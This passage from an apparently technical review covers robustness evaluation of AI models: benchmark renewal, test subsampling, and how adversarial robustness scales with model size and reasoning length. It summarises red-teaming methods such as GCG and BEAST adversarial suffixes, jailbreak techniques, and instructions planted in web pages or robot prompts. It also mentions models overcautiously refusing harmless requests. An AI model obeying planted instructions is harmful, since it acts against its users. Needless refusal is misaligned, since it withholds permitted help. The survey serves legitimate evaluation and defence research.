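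Regularly replacing a test's questions keeps them newer than the training data. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) automates this by building questions from facts that changed after a model's training data ended, and compares the model's scores on these with its scores on questions about older facts. However, each new edition makes trends harder to follow, because the same model's scores on two equally difficult sets of questions differ by chance. Repeating some private questions in each edition gives testers a fixed basis for comparison.

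Some tests are not worth renewing. Scale AI lists its deprecated adversarial leaderboard under the heading "Legacy", along with older tests of coding and mathematics. It keeps the leaderboard's methods and definitions of harm online, so readers can interpret old scores without mistaking them for current ones. A retirement notice is most useful when it explains what went wrong, as OpenAI's did for SWE-bench Verified, so that designers of the next benchmark can avoid the same faults.

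### TrustGen's generated tests

A program can also write new items on demand. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, built a system called TrustGen that does this for truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, ethics and what they call advanced AI risks. It works in three stages:

- The metadata curator gathers raw material from existing datasets, from the web through a browsing agent, or from a language model.
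- The test case builder turns the material into questions with known answers. From the statement that spitting in public is uncivilised, it might produce "Is spitting in public considered good behavior?", with "No" as the answer.
- The contextual variator rewords the question, changes its length or turns it into another format, such as multiple choice.

People then check whether the meaning of every item has shifted and whether the item is good enough to use. For each property, the system converts all results to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and averages them.

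The 2025 edition lists 37 models. According to the Hoover Institution, the 2026 conference version has 39 because it covers 21 language models, up from 19. The scores below come from the 2025 edition.

| Kind of model | Number | Highest overall score | Lowest overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image | 8 | CogView-3-Plus, 75.0 | HunyuanDiT, 68.8 |
| Language | 19 | o1-mini, 82.8 | Claude 3 Haiku, 74.9 |
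| Vision-language | 10 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 75.5 | Llama 3.2 90B Vision, 47.3 |

Huang and colleagues' main conclusions are that recent models generally do well but still have weak spots, that some open models match the best closed ones, that the leading models have moved closer together, and that changes in one property affect others. For example, some language models had become so cautious that they refused harmless requests. The 2026 version names hallucination, fairness and privacy as the largest remaining gaps.

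The scores only partly support these conclusions. Among language models, the open Llama 3.1 70B scored 82.4, almost level with GPT-4o at 82.6. Among vision-language models, however, all three open models scored below every closed model except GLM-4V-Plus, and the scores span 28 points, which is not a narrow range. Small differences between the language models mean little, because for 16 of the 19, the published fairness score matches the privacy score to two decimal places, probably because of a copying error. If a correction changed one of those scores by 7 points, the model's average would move by one point, more than the gap between first and fifth place.

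A model that writes test questions can bias what the test measures. It may favor topics it handles well, word questions in a way that suits related models, or leave out questions too hard for it to write. Huang and colleagues don't let the models they evaluate write complete test items, and they take the correct answers from the source material. Those models may still paraphrase items or supply parts of them, so some of their style can remain. One check would be to have two unrelated models each generate a version of the test and see whether the ranking changes.

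Generating a test doesn't guarantee that it is unseen either. To test the robustness of language models, TrustGen uses a program to alter items from existing datasets, so a model's training data may include the originals. Items built from one template also share a pattern, which can lead to the distributional leaks in the table above.

### Testing fewer items

Renewing a benchmark means running the models again, which can take a lot of money and computing time. The HELM evaluation of 30 models took about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and almost 20,000 hours of processor time for open ones. Repeated runs and human checks add to this. Before its audit, OpenAI ran o3 64 times, or 32,000 attempts if each run covered all 500 tasks. The audit itself took at least 828 expert reviews.

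The simplest way to shorten an evaluation is to test a random sample of the items. For a benchmark of 14,000 items and a model that scores 70%, a sample of 100 gives a standard error of 4.6 points. That is precise enough to tell a good model from a poor one, but not to separate models with similar scores.

A method called tinyBenchmarks, which Maia Polo and colleagues published in 2024, chooses the items more carefully. It starts with the answers that many earlier models gave to the full benchmark and fits a model from educational testing, known as item response theory:

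$$P(\text{model } i \text{ answers item } j \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_j \cdot \theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here θᵢ describes the abilities of model *i*, aⱼ the abilities that item *j* requires, and bⱼ its difficulty. The method groups items that behave alike, keeps one from each group, and weights it by the size of the group. A new model answers only these items, and its answers are used to estimate θ and predict how it would do on the rest. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, 100 chosen items estimated the full score to within about 2 points on average. For a model scoring 70%, a random sample would need roughly 330 items to be as accurate, so random sampling alone would achieve most of the reduction in test size.

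The estimate depends on new models failing in the same way as old ones. Suppose earlier models nearly always got a chemistry question and a law question both right or both wrong, so the subset keeps only the chemistry question. If a developer trains a model heavily on chemistry, a correct answer to that question will also count as a correct answer to the law question. A leaked subset is also easier to memorise than the full benchmark.

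Robustness tests can break the same assumption even when the model hasn't changed. Two questions that give similar results in their original form may give quite different results when a tester rewords them or blurs their images, because only one depends on a small detail. A subset chosen to estimate accuracy on the original items may therefore give a poor estimate of how much accuracy drops on the altered ones. To check the estimate, the tester can run the model on a random sample of the remaining items, in both original and altered form, and compare the results with those the subset predicted. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the tester needs to choose the subset again, using answers to the altered items as well.

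## How far results carry to larger models

By the time a robustness study appears, the developer of the tested model has often released a bigger one. Whether the old results still apply depends on what else the developer changed. A successor usually has more parameters, but it may also have new training data, more safety training and more computing time for each answer. Any of these can make the model more or less robust, so studies that vary one at a time are a better guide to whether results carry over than comparisons of successive products.

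### An early result in favour of size

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), researchers at Google and two universities tested four OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family on film reviews. Each prompt contained 16 positive and 16 negative examples, followed by a sentence to classify. The labels were "foo" and "bar", so the models had to work out their meaning from the examples. In the shifted tests, the examples came from one collection of reviews and the test sentence from another. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

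| Examples | Test sentences | ada | babbage | curie | davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 80 | 91 | 94 | 93 |
| SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | 54 | 63 | 90 | 93 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 | 44 | 61 | 90 | 92 |

The smallest model lost up to 36 points and the largest lost at most 1. OpenAI did not disclose the sizes of these versions, so the researchers assumed that they increase from left to right. Each score is based on 100 sentences, so its standard error is about 5 points near 50%. The smallest model's scores of 54% and 44% are therefore consistent with guessing, and it had probably stopped doing the task. The larger models were better at learning an unfamiliar labelling from examples, which is a narrower skill than general robustness.

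That skill also made larger models easier to mislead. When the researchers kept the ordinary labels but swapped them in every example, small models mostly kept giving their usual answers. A later and more capable model, text-davinci-002, followed the false examples, and its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. GPT-4 also followed misleading system prompts more readily than GPT-3.5 did. Training affected the results even when model size stayed the same. With swapped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, while the same models did no worse than guessing after further training on instructions.

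### Size alone in two model families

Isolating the effect of size requires many models that differ in little else. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested Pythia, a family of ten open language models that all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The models had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters after being converted into classifiers. The paper also tested Qwen2.5, a stronger family, at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 isolates size less well because, by the paper's estimate, its smallest model trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 10.5 trillion.

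They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples of a task with two possible answers. The tasks were spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive (IMDB), choosing the more helpful or the more harmless of two chatbot conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words. They did not fine-tune Qwen2.5 on the password or word-length tasks.

All three attacks add meaningless tokens to the input. RandomToken repeatedly tries random sets of ten tokens. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens, tries them, and keeps the best. BEAST needs no gradients and builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven best candidates at each step.

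Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word length, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and on choosing the more harmless conversation, but not on spam. Accuracy before the attack doesn't explain the spam result, since even the smallest Pythia model scored at least 98%. The researchers trained each classifier with at least three random seeds, so a single unusual run probably doesn't explain it either.

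Larger models consistently resisted attacks better in one experiment, in which Howe and colleagues tested the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. These models had already had safety training, and the researchers suspect that larger models learn more from the same amount of it. Even before any attack, the smallest model refused only about 56% of the requests, compared with 98% for the largest.

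*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports a more favourable trend across 21 pretrained models, which had to learn a task from examples in an adversarially altered prompt. Among models with at least 70% accuracy on unaltered prompts, those with larger capacity generally tolerated more alteration. The trend was uneven, and one model with 3 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 7 billion. Models below 70% accuracy tolerated almost no alteration, whatever their size. Some of the apparent benefit of size, both here and in the film-review experiment, may arise because a model must be able to do a task before it can do it robustly.

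### What attackers and defenders get for their computing

A success rate at one attack strength doesn't show how fast the attacker's chances improve with effort. Howe and colleagues therefore related the success rate ρ to the computing κ spent on the attack:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

While ρ is small, it grows roughly in proportion to κᵃ. If *a* is 0.5, for example, using 100 times as much compute raises the success rate from 0.1% to about 1%. Success rose smoothly with compute in both families. The slope *a* was often lower for larger models, although BEAST's slope on spam was higher for them.

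Every attack has to run the model, so attacking a larger model always takes more compute in absolute terms. To compare sizes fairly, the researchers divided the compute used in an attack by the compute used in pretraining, which is about 6*ND* operations for *N* parameters and *D* training tokens. The compute needed to run the model also grows in proportion to *N*, so *N* cancels out of the ratio for Pythia, where *D* is constant. Larger Pythia models needed more attack steps as well as more compute per step. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers of steps, so the larger ones took more compute to attack mostly because each step took more.

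*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found the same gap between the computing an attack requires and the model's robustness in chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models took more computing to attack, but their resistance did not rise by as much, and the benefit of size depended on the attack. With the same amount of computing, the largest model was 18 times as exploitable with JailBroken, which applies known jailbreak techniques, as with GCG. A safety estimate based on the computing GCG requires would be of little use against an attacker who can use JailBroken, which requires less.

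Howe and colleagues then hardened the classifiers with adversarial training. In each round they attacked some training examples, added 200 altered ones to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and the ordinary data. On several tasks the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation overall because each round required more. Larger models that started with an advantage kept it but did not extend it.

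The training also gave some protection against attacks it had not covered, and larger models benefited more than smaller ones when the new attack was only slightly different from the old one. Models of every size trained against GCG became more resistant to BEAST. When the attacker moved the extra tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection, while some smaller ones stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, no model size had reliable protection, although the researchers ran that test with only one seed.

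To compare the two sides, they measured how much computing an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the slope *m* of this curve gives

$$\text{attack computing needed} \propto (\text{defence computing})^{m}$$

With a slope of *m* = 1, an attacker would have to double their budget whenever the defender did. The slope was below 1 for every model size. At *m* = 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's budget would force the attacker to increase theirs only 1.4 times (2^0.5). If both sides keep doubling their budgets for a fixed model, the attacker gains ground.

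For larger models, however, the whole curve moved in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if this continues. They are extrapolating from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and the slope was worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. A developer also trains the model only once, while the attacker's compute is measured for a single input, so a slope below 1 doesn't show which side uses more compute in total.

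### A straight line for image classifiers

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a much more regular trend in 36 vision models. With *N* for the number of parameters, they fitted the average attack success rate, in per cent, as

$$\text{ASR}(N) = 141.18 - 13.39\log_{10} N$$

Multiplying *N* by ten adds 1 to the logarithm, so

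$$\text{ASR}(10N) - \text{ASR}(N) = -13.39$$

The formula gives a rate of 34.1% for a model with 100 million parameters and 20.7% for one with a billion, a relative drop of about two fifths.

The line can't extend far beyond the tested models, because it gives negative success rates above about 35 billion parameters, 12 times the size of the largest model in the study. Individual models within the tested range can also be far from the line. SwinV2-L, with 198 million parameters, has a predicted success rate of 30.1% but an actual rate of 16.8%. That difference is as large as the predicted effect of making the model ten times bigger.

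"Attack" also means something weaker here than in the work on hostile inputs. The average covers random colour changes, two types of geometric mask, object manipulations, the corruptions of ImageNet-C, and the drawings and other renditions of ImageNet-R. None of these searches for the worst image for a particular model, and Zimmerli and colleagues say that gradient-based attacks still need testing. The formula would give an attack success rate of about 9% for a model with 7 billion parameters. But Malik and colleagues, working on a different task, reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy to zero with a gradient-based procedure.

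The vision study also illustrates how hard it is to separate size from training data. On its own, a tenfold increase in training images went with a fall of 3.16 points. But larger models tended to have larger training sets, with a correlation of 0.59, so Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once:

$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\log_{10} N$$

The apparent effect of data shrinks to 0.46 points. The rest came from model size, as a standard identity for linear regression shows:

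$$\text{slope for data alone} = \text{slope for data} + \text{slope for size} \times \delta$$

Here δ is the average rise in log₁₀ *N* when the training set grows tenfold. Solving −3.16 = −0.46 − 12.53δ gives δ = 0.22, so models with ten times as many images were typically about 1.6 times as large. The small remaining effect fits the earlier finding that more data of the same kind does not raise effective robustness. Data may still be important, since the most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million selected images and slightly outperformed models that had seen about 155 times as many.

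Training method could also matter more than size. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a small model with 26 million parameters, on pictures covered by geometric masks. The fine-tuned model came close to human accuracy on a ten-class test with such masks, while the ordinary ResNet-50 had trouble with even faint ones. The gain carried over to new mask shapes but not to new colours. Only six people took part in the comparison.

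### Longer reasoning at answer time

A developer can also use more computation for each answer by letting the model reason for longer. This effect is easier to isolate than the effect of size because the parameters stay the same. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested it at OpenAI on two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*.

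In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text. The attacker could write anything in the block to try to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. Some attacks filled the block with many examples of the wrong behaviour. In others, a second language model revised its attack up to 25 times. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also helped when attackers planted instructions in a web page the model was reading.

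Human attackers also found o1-preview harder to beat when it reasoned for longer. Forty people attacked the model without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (shortest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
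| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Each level's average comes from only 20 successful prompts. If every attempt at a level had the same chance of success, the standard error would be about 2.5 attempts at the shortest level and 5 at the longest. The gap between these two levels is therefore about twice its standard error, and the levels in between can't be ranked. Reused prompts worked about equally often at the three longest levels.

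Longer reasoning did not help in every case:

- With requests that could have harmless uses, the attacking model removed the signs of bad intent and succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level. Zaremba and colleagues think that many of these replies did not break OpenAI's rules, even though the grader marked them as harmful.
- When the attacker's goal took some work, such as multiplying the right answer by seven, a little more reasoning at first raised the success rate. The model needed the extra time to carry out the attacker's instruction.
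- An attacker with access to the parameters could replace tokens with vectors that match no real word. Enough of these remained effective at the reasoning lengths tested.
- A "think less" prompt tried to make the model cut its reasoning short. It worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, and a developer could detect it by watching for unusually short reasoning.

Independent researchers found a similar pattern in open models. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and forced each to reason for between 100 and 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time at the shortest length and 75% at the longest. With more reasoning, it also became better at not revealing a secret contained in its prompt. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed with reasoning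 length.

The result reversed for the reasoning itself, which some services show to users. In one model with 14 billion parameters, the share of reasoning texts free of the planted instruction's effects fell from about 90% to below 20%. Longer texts have more chances to reveal something they shouldn't. If each token independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so, a 100-token text would reveal something about 1% of the time and a 16,000-token text about 80% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the tendency. How much this matters depends on the attack. A password in visible reasoning is a leak even if the final answer omits it, but a model that mentions a planted instruction and then ignores it may have done no harm.

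For images, longer reasoning helped much less. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out that when Zaremba and colleagues tested a vision version of o1, the most reasoning they tried cut the success rate of adversarial images only from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning helps only if the model can still make sense of the altered image.

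To test this, the researchers compared three versions of LLaVA with different amounts of adversarial training. An attacker altered an image to make each model produce an insult, and in half of the runs the prompt also told the model to ignore any text in the picture. The researchers measured the attacker's loss, which is high when the model is unlikely to produce the insult. For the most hardened version, the instruction raised this loss from 12.4 to 21.1 after 300 steps. It made almost no difference for the moderately hardened version, and the attack on ordinary LLaVA succeeded despite it. Each result averages only two runs, and a higher loss does not necessarily mean a lower success rate. However, the explanation is supported by another experiment, in which a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters gained little from extra reasoning until the researchers hardened its image encoder.

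*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, in tasks designed to provoke this. It had little such effect on older tasks where larger models do worse, which suggests that size and reasoning length cause different kinds of failure. Testing a bigger model therefore can't replace testing the same model with a longer reasoning setting.

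### When the larger model is a different product

Many comparisons of model size use whatever models are available. Suppose one company sells models with 10 and 30 billion parameters and little safety training, and attacks succeed against them 60% and 65% of the time. Another sells models with 100 and 300 billion parameters and thorough safety training, and attacks succeed 20% and 25% of the time. A plot of all four models would make larger models look more robust, although the larger model at each company is more vulnerable. The identity used above for training data also applies here, with safety training as the missing variable.

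Larger models can also appear less robust than smaller ones. In *RIPA* (2026), which tested language models that control robots, Llama-3.3-70B obeyed planted instructions in every run. The much smaller Llama-3-8B resisted one type, a direct order to override its task, in all 100 runs. The researchers warn that their models also differ in family, safety training and hosting company, so they claim only that size is not enough to make a model robust. The 100 runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they were done at temperature zero, where a model tends to repeat the same answer.

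*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) attacked ten models with 12 billion to a trillion parameters over several turns of conversation. Across nine of them, the correlation between size and attack success was −0.12. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.73 to 0.59, so the study can't rule out a strong relationship in either direction. Attacks on the smallest and largest models both succeeded at least 97% of the time, which also makes any effect of size hard to detect. The number of queries an attack needs can still distinguish models with success rates this high.

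Testers usually can't plot robustness against size for the leading closed models. The companies behind the 15 models in Cisco's 2026 comparison, for example, don't publish their parameter counts. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than GPT-5.2 on single prompts and about the same in conversations, but outsiders can't tell how much size, data or safety training contributed. Greater capability doesn't guarantee consistency either, since a weaker agent in the Princeton agent study was more consistent than a stronger one. Settings that customers control, such as the reasoning switch on Grok 4.1 Fast, are easier to study, though the switch may change more than the length of the reasoning.

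### Testing a claim about size

A sound test uses models of several sizes from one family, with the same training data and fine-tuning, and repeats the fine-tuning with different random seeds. It also needs several attack strengths, because an attack that always fails or always succeeds can't reveal a trend. To separate the effect of size from that of safety training, the tester needs a version with the training and one without it at every size.

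The tester can then fit a line to the results, preferably with success rates on the logit scale so that predictions stay between 0 and 100%:

$$\text{logit}(\text{ASR}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x, \qquad x = \log_{10} N$$

For *k* models, let *s* be the typical scatter of the points around the line, and let S be the sum of the squared distances of their *x* values from the average x̄. The standard error of the slope is s/√S. For a new model at x₀, the standard error of the prediction is

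$$s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}+\frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{S}}$$

The last term grows as the new model gets further from those already tested. Suppose five models range from 0.1 to 10 billion parameters, evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale, and the fitted success rate falls from 60% to 31% over that range. The line predicts 20% for a model with 100 billion parameters. If the points scatter by 0.3 on the logit scale, which is about 5 percentage points near 20%, the 95% interval for that prediction runs from 5% to 55%. The 95% interval for the slope just includes zero, so even the direction of the trend is uncertain.

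A tester should also leave the largest model out of the fit, predict its result, and then compare the prediction with the actual result. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) shows how this prediction can fail. It attacked three models that score the quality of chatbot replies, all from one series, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The middle model was generally the most robust, so a tester who had seen only the two smaller ones would have expected the largest to be even more robust. On one attack, which inserts sentences into the text, the success rate rose with size. The three models started from different versions of Llama, so size may not be the only cause, and three points are too few to distinguish a real change in the trend from noise.

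## How far results carry to other fields and to real use

Results can fail to carry over even when the model stays the same, because its inputs in real use differ from those in the tests. A hospital that wants a model to read scans will rarely find a benchmark made from its own scans, so it has to judge the model by results on other images, in other fields or under artificial conditions.

### From synthetic shifts to natural ones

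Robustness to synthetic corruptions correlated only weakly with robustness to a natural shift when Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. This matters because testers would like to use synthetic corruptions, which are easy to make, as a stand-in for natural shifts. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, meaning accuracy beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts, had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounts for only about 6% (0.24²) of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

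ImageNetV2 may make the link look weaker than it is. Among the more accurate models, even those furthest above the line were only 1 to 2 points above it, and noise can hide a real relationship when models differ so little. However, Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on the other natural shifts they tried.

There were exceptions. Models trained against adversarial attacks had 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test that scores a model on the worst of several nearly identical video frames. They still got fewer of those frames right than ordinary models, because the training had lowered their overall accuracy. A model trained on heavily altered images had 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions. Training on synthetically altered images can therefore help with some natural shifts, but a tester can't assume that it will.

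*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) found the same split for CLIP. The table compares two models of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other trained as part of CLIP and used zero-shot. Stylized ImageNet consists of ImageNet photographs repainted in other styles.

| Test set | Kind of shift | Trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
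|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | None | 76.1 | 59.9 |
| ImageNet-R | Natural | 35.1 | 60.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Natural | 22.2 | 35.5 |
| ImageNet-C | Synthetic | 39.2 | 26.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet | Synthetic | 20.2 | 12.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is less robust to synthetic shifts, but its lower accuracy on ordinary images explains much of this result. From ImageNet to ImageNet-C, CLIP's accuracy fell 33 points and the ImageNet model's fell 37, although CLIP kept a smaller share of its original accuracy (45% against 51%). The ImageNet model is the better choice for blurred photographs of ImageNet's classes, and CLIP is much better for drawings.

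Later work found similar reversals in models that answer questions about video. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models on driving videos with artificial rain, snow, fog or darkness, and on 572 videos filmed in real bad weather or at night. MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat the 8-billion-parameter Cosmos-Reason2 under all four artificial conditions and lost to it under all four real ones. The two sets used different footage and different questions, so the reversal may not come from the weather alone. Still, a buyer choosing between the two models by their artificial-weather results would have picked the one that did worse on the real videos.

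Training on the synthetic videos raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on real footage from 76.7% to 81.1%. Some of that gain could come from practice with the type of question. Training on the undamaged videos for comparison would test this. A synthetic test can therefore be a poor guide to which model is best and still provide useful training images.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

An adopter often has thousands of new inputs but no answer key for them. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate accuracy on such inputs from how often pairs of models give the same answer:

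1. Run several neural networks on a labelled in-distribution (ID) test and on the unlabelled new inputs.
2. For each pair of models, compute the share of inputs on which they agree, separately for the two sets.
3. Plot agreement on the new inputs against agreement on the ID test, using the probit scale, and fit a straight line with slope *a* and intercept *b*.
4. Apply the same slope and intercept to each model's ID accuracy.

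In symbols, with Φ⁻¹ for the probit, the tester fits the first equation and then uses the second:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

$$\text{estimated accuracy}_{\text{new}} = \Phi\bigl(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{ID}}) + b\bigr)$$

For ImageNetV2, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. If a model has 80% accuracy on ImageNet, the probit of its accuracy is 0.842. Multiplying by 0.972 and subtracting 0.274 gives 0.544, which converts back to an estimated accuracy of 70.7% on ImageNetV2. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to the true accuracies gives 68.7%, so the estimate is 2 percentage points too high.

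The method works because, on many shifts, the line for agreement nearly coincides with the line for accuracy. Nobody has fully explained why, and the match held for neural networks but not for older kinds of classifier. When the points for agreement don't form a line, those for accuracy usually don't either, so a tester can see without any labels that the estimates may be unreliable. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, the agreement line had an R² of only 0.226, and the estimates were off by 5.5 percentage points on average.

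Estimates can be poor even when the line fits well. On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, the agreement line had an R² of 0.996, but its slope was 0.839, compared with 0.768 for the accuracy line. The average error was 3.9 points, nearly double the 2-point maximum that Baek and colleagues give for cases where the method applies.

Estimating accuracy from agreement is also harder when models share a starting point. Adopters often fine-tune one foundation model several times, and those versions tend to make the same mistakes on new inputs, so they agree too often and the method overestimates their accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared ways of making the versions differ. For CLIP on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, shuffling the training data gave estimates that were off by an average of 37.0% of the true accuracy. Starting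 each version with a different random final layer reduced this error to 14.6%, which is still almost 9 points for a model whose true accuracy is 60%.

The usual pattern, in which models with higher ID accuracy are also more accurate on new data, can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on coloured digits whose colour usually matched the label, and added wrong labels to the training data. Among models that also fitted the wrong labels, those with higher ID accuracy had lower accuracy on new data. The usual pattern returned when training stopped early. Checking a few hundred true labels is the only reliable way to guard against such reversals.

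### Medical images

The ways an input can be corrupted differ from field to field. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore used GPT-4o to choose plausible corruptions for each of six fields. It found that a design choice such as higher image resolution improved robustness in some fields but not in others.

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test for medicine, with 40 kinds of perturbation across eight types of imaging. Twelve are general, such as noise and blur. The other 28 imitate faults of particular equipment or procedures, such as the streaks that metal implants cause in CT scans or bubbles in front of an endoscope. Cui and colleagues set five levels of strength for the perturbations using structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images and fell to between 0.50 and 0.59 at the strongest level. Perturbations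 with the same score can differ in how much medical damage they do, because a small streak across a tumour can matter more than noise over the whole image.

They tested five vision-language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate at answering questions about clean images, at 67.0%, but its accuracy fell by 36.1 points on the perturbed ones. GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and fell by about 6 points, and Google's medical model MedGemma fell by 3.1. Gemini's drop is so much larger than the others that a tester should check for refusals and empty replies before concluding that it misread the images.

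MedGemma's score fell far more when it had to draw a box around a named structure, from 65.4% to 22.3%. Cui and colleagues had fine-tuned it for this task with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. They suggest that fine-tuning made the model fragile. But MedGemma answered questions without fine-tuning, so the two tests differ in both task and training. Another possible explanation is that placing a box precisely requires a clearer image.

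Cui and colleagues ran a better test of fine-tuning on two other models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, which outline structures in an image. They fine-tuned each model in several ways and measured how much its outline overlapped with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average overlap over five datasets.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Clean overlap | Drop, general perturbations | Drop, medical perturbations |
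|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM | All parameters | 0.91 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| MedSAM | LoRA | 0.83 | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| SAM-Med2D | All parameters | 0.90 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| SAM-Med2D | LoRA | 0.77 | 0.053 | 0.057 |

Cui and colleagues report that LoRA's overall drop was nearly double that of full fine-tuning, 0.048 against 0.025. Most of the difference comes from SAM-Med2D. LoRA also did clearly worse on clean images, and the published settings list the same learning rate and training length for every method. Because LoRA often needs a higher learning rate, the LoRA models may have been undertrained. The results justify retesting robustness after fine-tuning, but they don't show that LoRA always reduces it.

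Cui and colleagues also stress that 9 of the 15 most damaging perturbations were medical, but for the fully fine-tuned models, medical perturbations did about as much damage on average as general ones. A list of medical perturbations is necessary because a general list leaves out faults that doctors will encounter, even if those faults do no more damage than general ones such as blur.

*MedFuzz* (2024) uses a language model to rewrite the patient description in written medical questions, aiming to make the tested model switch to a wrong answer without changing the answer a clinician would give. The rewrites target assumptions that hold in exam questions but not in a clinic.

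### Mental health

In mental health, a model can do harm without getting a fact wrong, for example by agreeing with a user's plan to hurt themselves. In *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six general and six specialised models and found that none did well on all eight properties they measured: reliability, crisis handling, safety, fairness, privacy, robustness, resistance to flattery, and ethics.

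The general models did better than the specialised ones on tests of knowledge and at recognising crises. GPT-5.1 was best at judging the severity of suicide risk, and GPT-4o-mini was best at naming the type of crisis. MentalLLaMA, a specialised model, scored 24.7% on medical exam questions about mental health. Two other specialised models, SoulChat2 and Simpsybot, refused only about 70% of harmful requests disguised to get past their safeguards. Most models of both kinds often classified violent thoughts as no crisis, and a buyer comparing average scores would not discover this fault.

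Specialised models had an advantage when the user's message was garbled. Xiong and colleagues altered characters, words or whole sentences at three intensities, then had GPT-4.1 grade the replies on a five-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 4.59 to 1.92, while specialised models generally declined more gradually. The advantage did not extend to classification, where Simpsybot's accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.21. Some of Claude's low marks could reflect the grading, since asking a user to explain an unreadable message may be sensible but might not score well for empathy.

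The specialised models differ from the general ones in size, age and original training, so these results don't show that specialised training is useless or harmful. For example, the 70-billion-parameter version of the medical model Meditron did much better on crises than the 8-billion one. A tester could measure the effect of specialising by comparing each specialised model with the model its developers started from. GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as GPT-5.1, which ranked first for emotional support, so human grading of a sample would make that ranking more convincing.

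### Other languages

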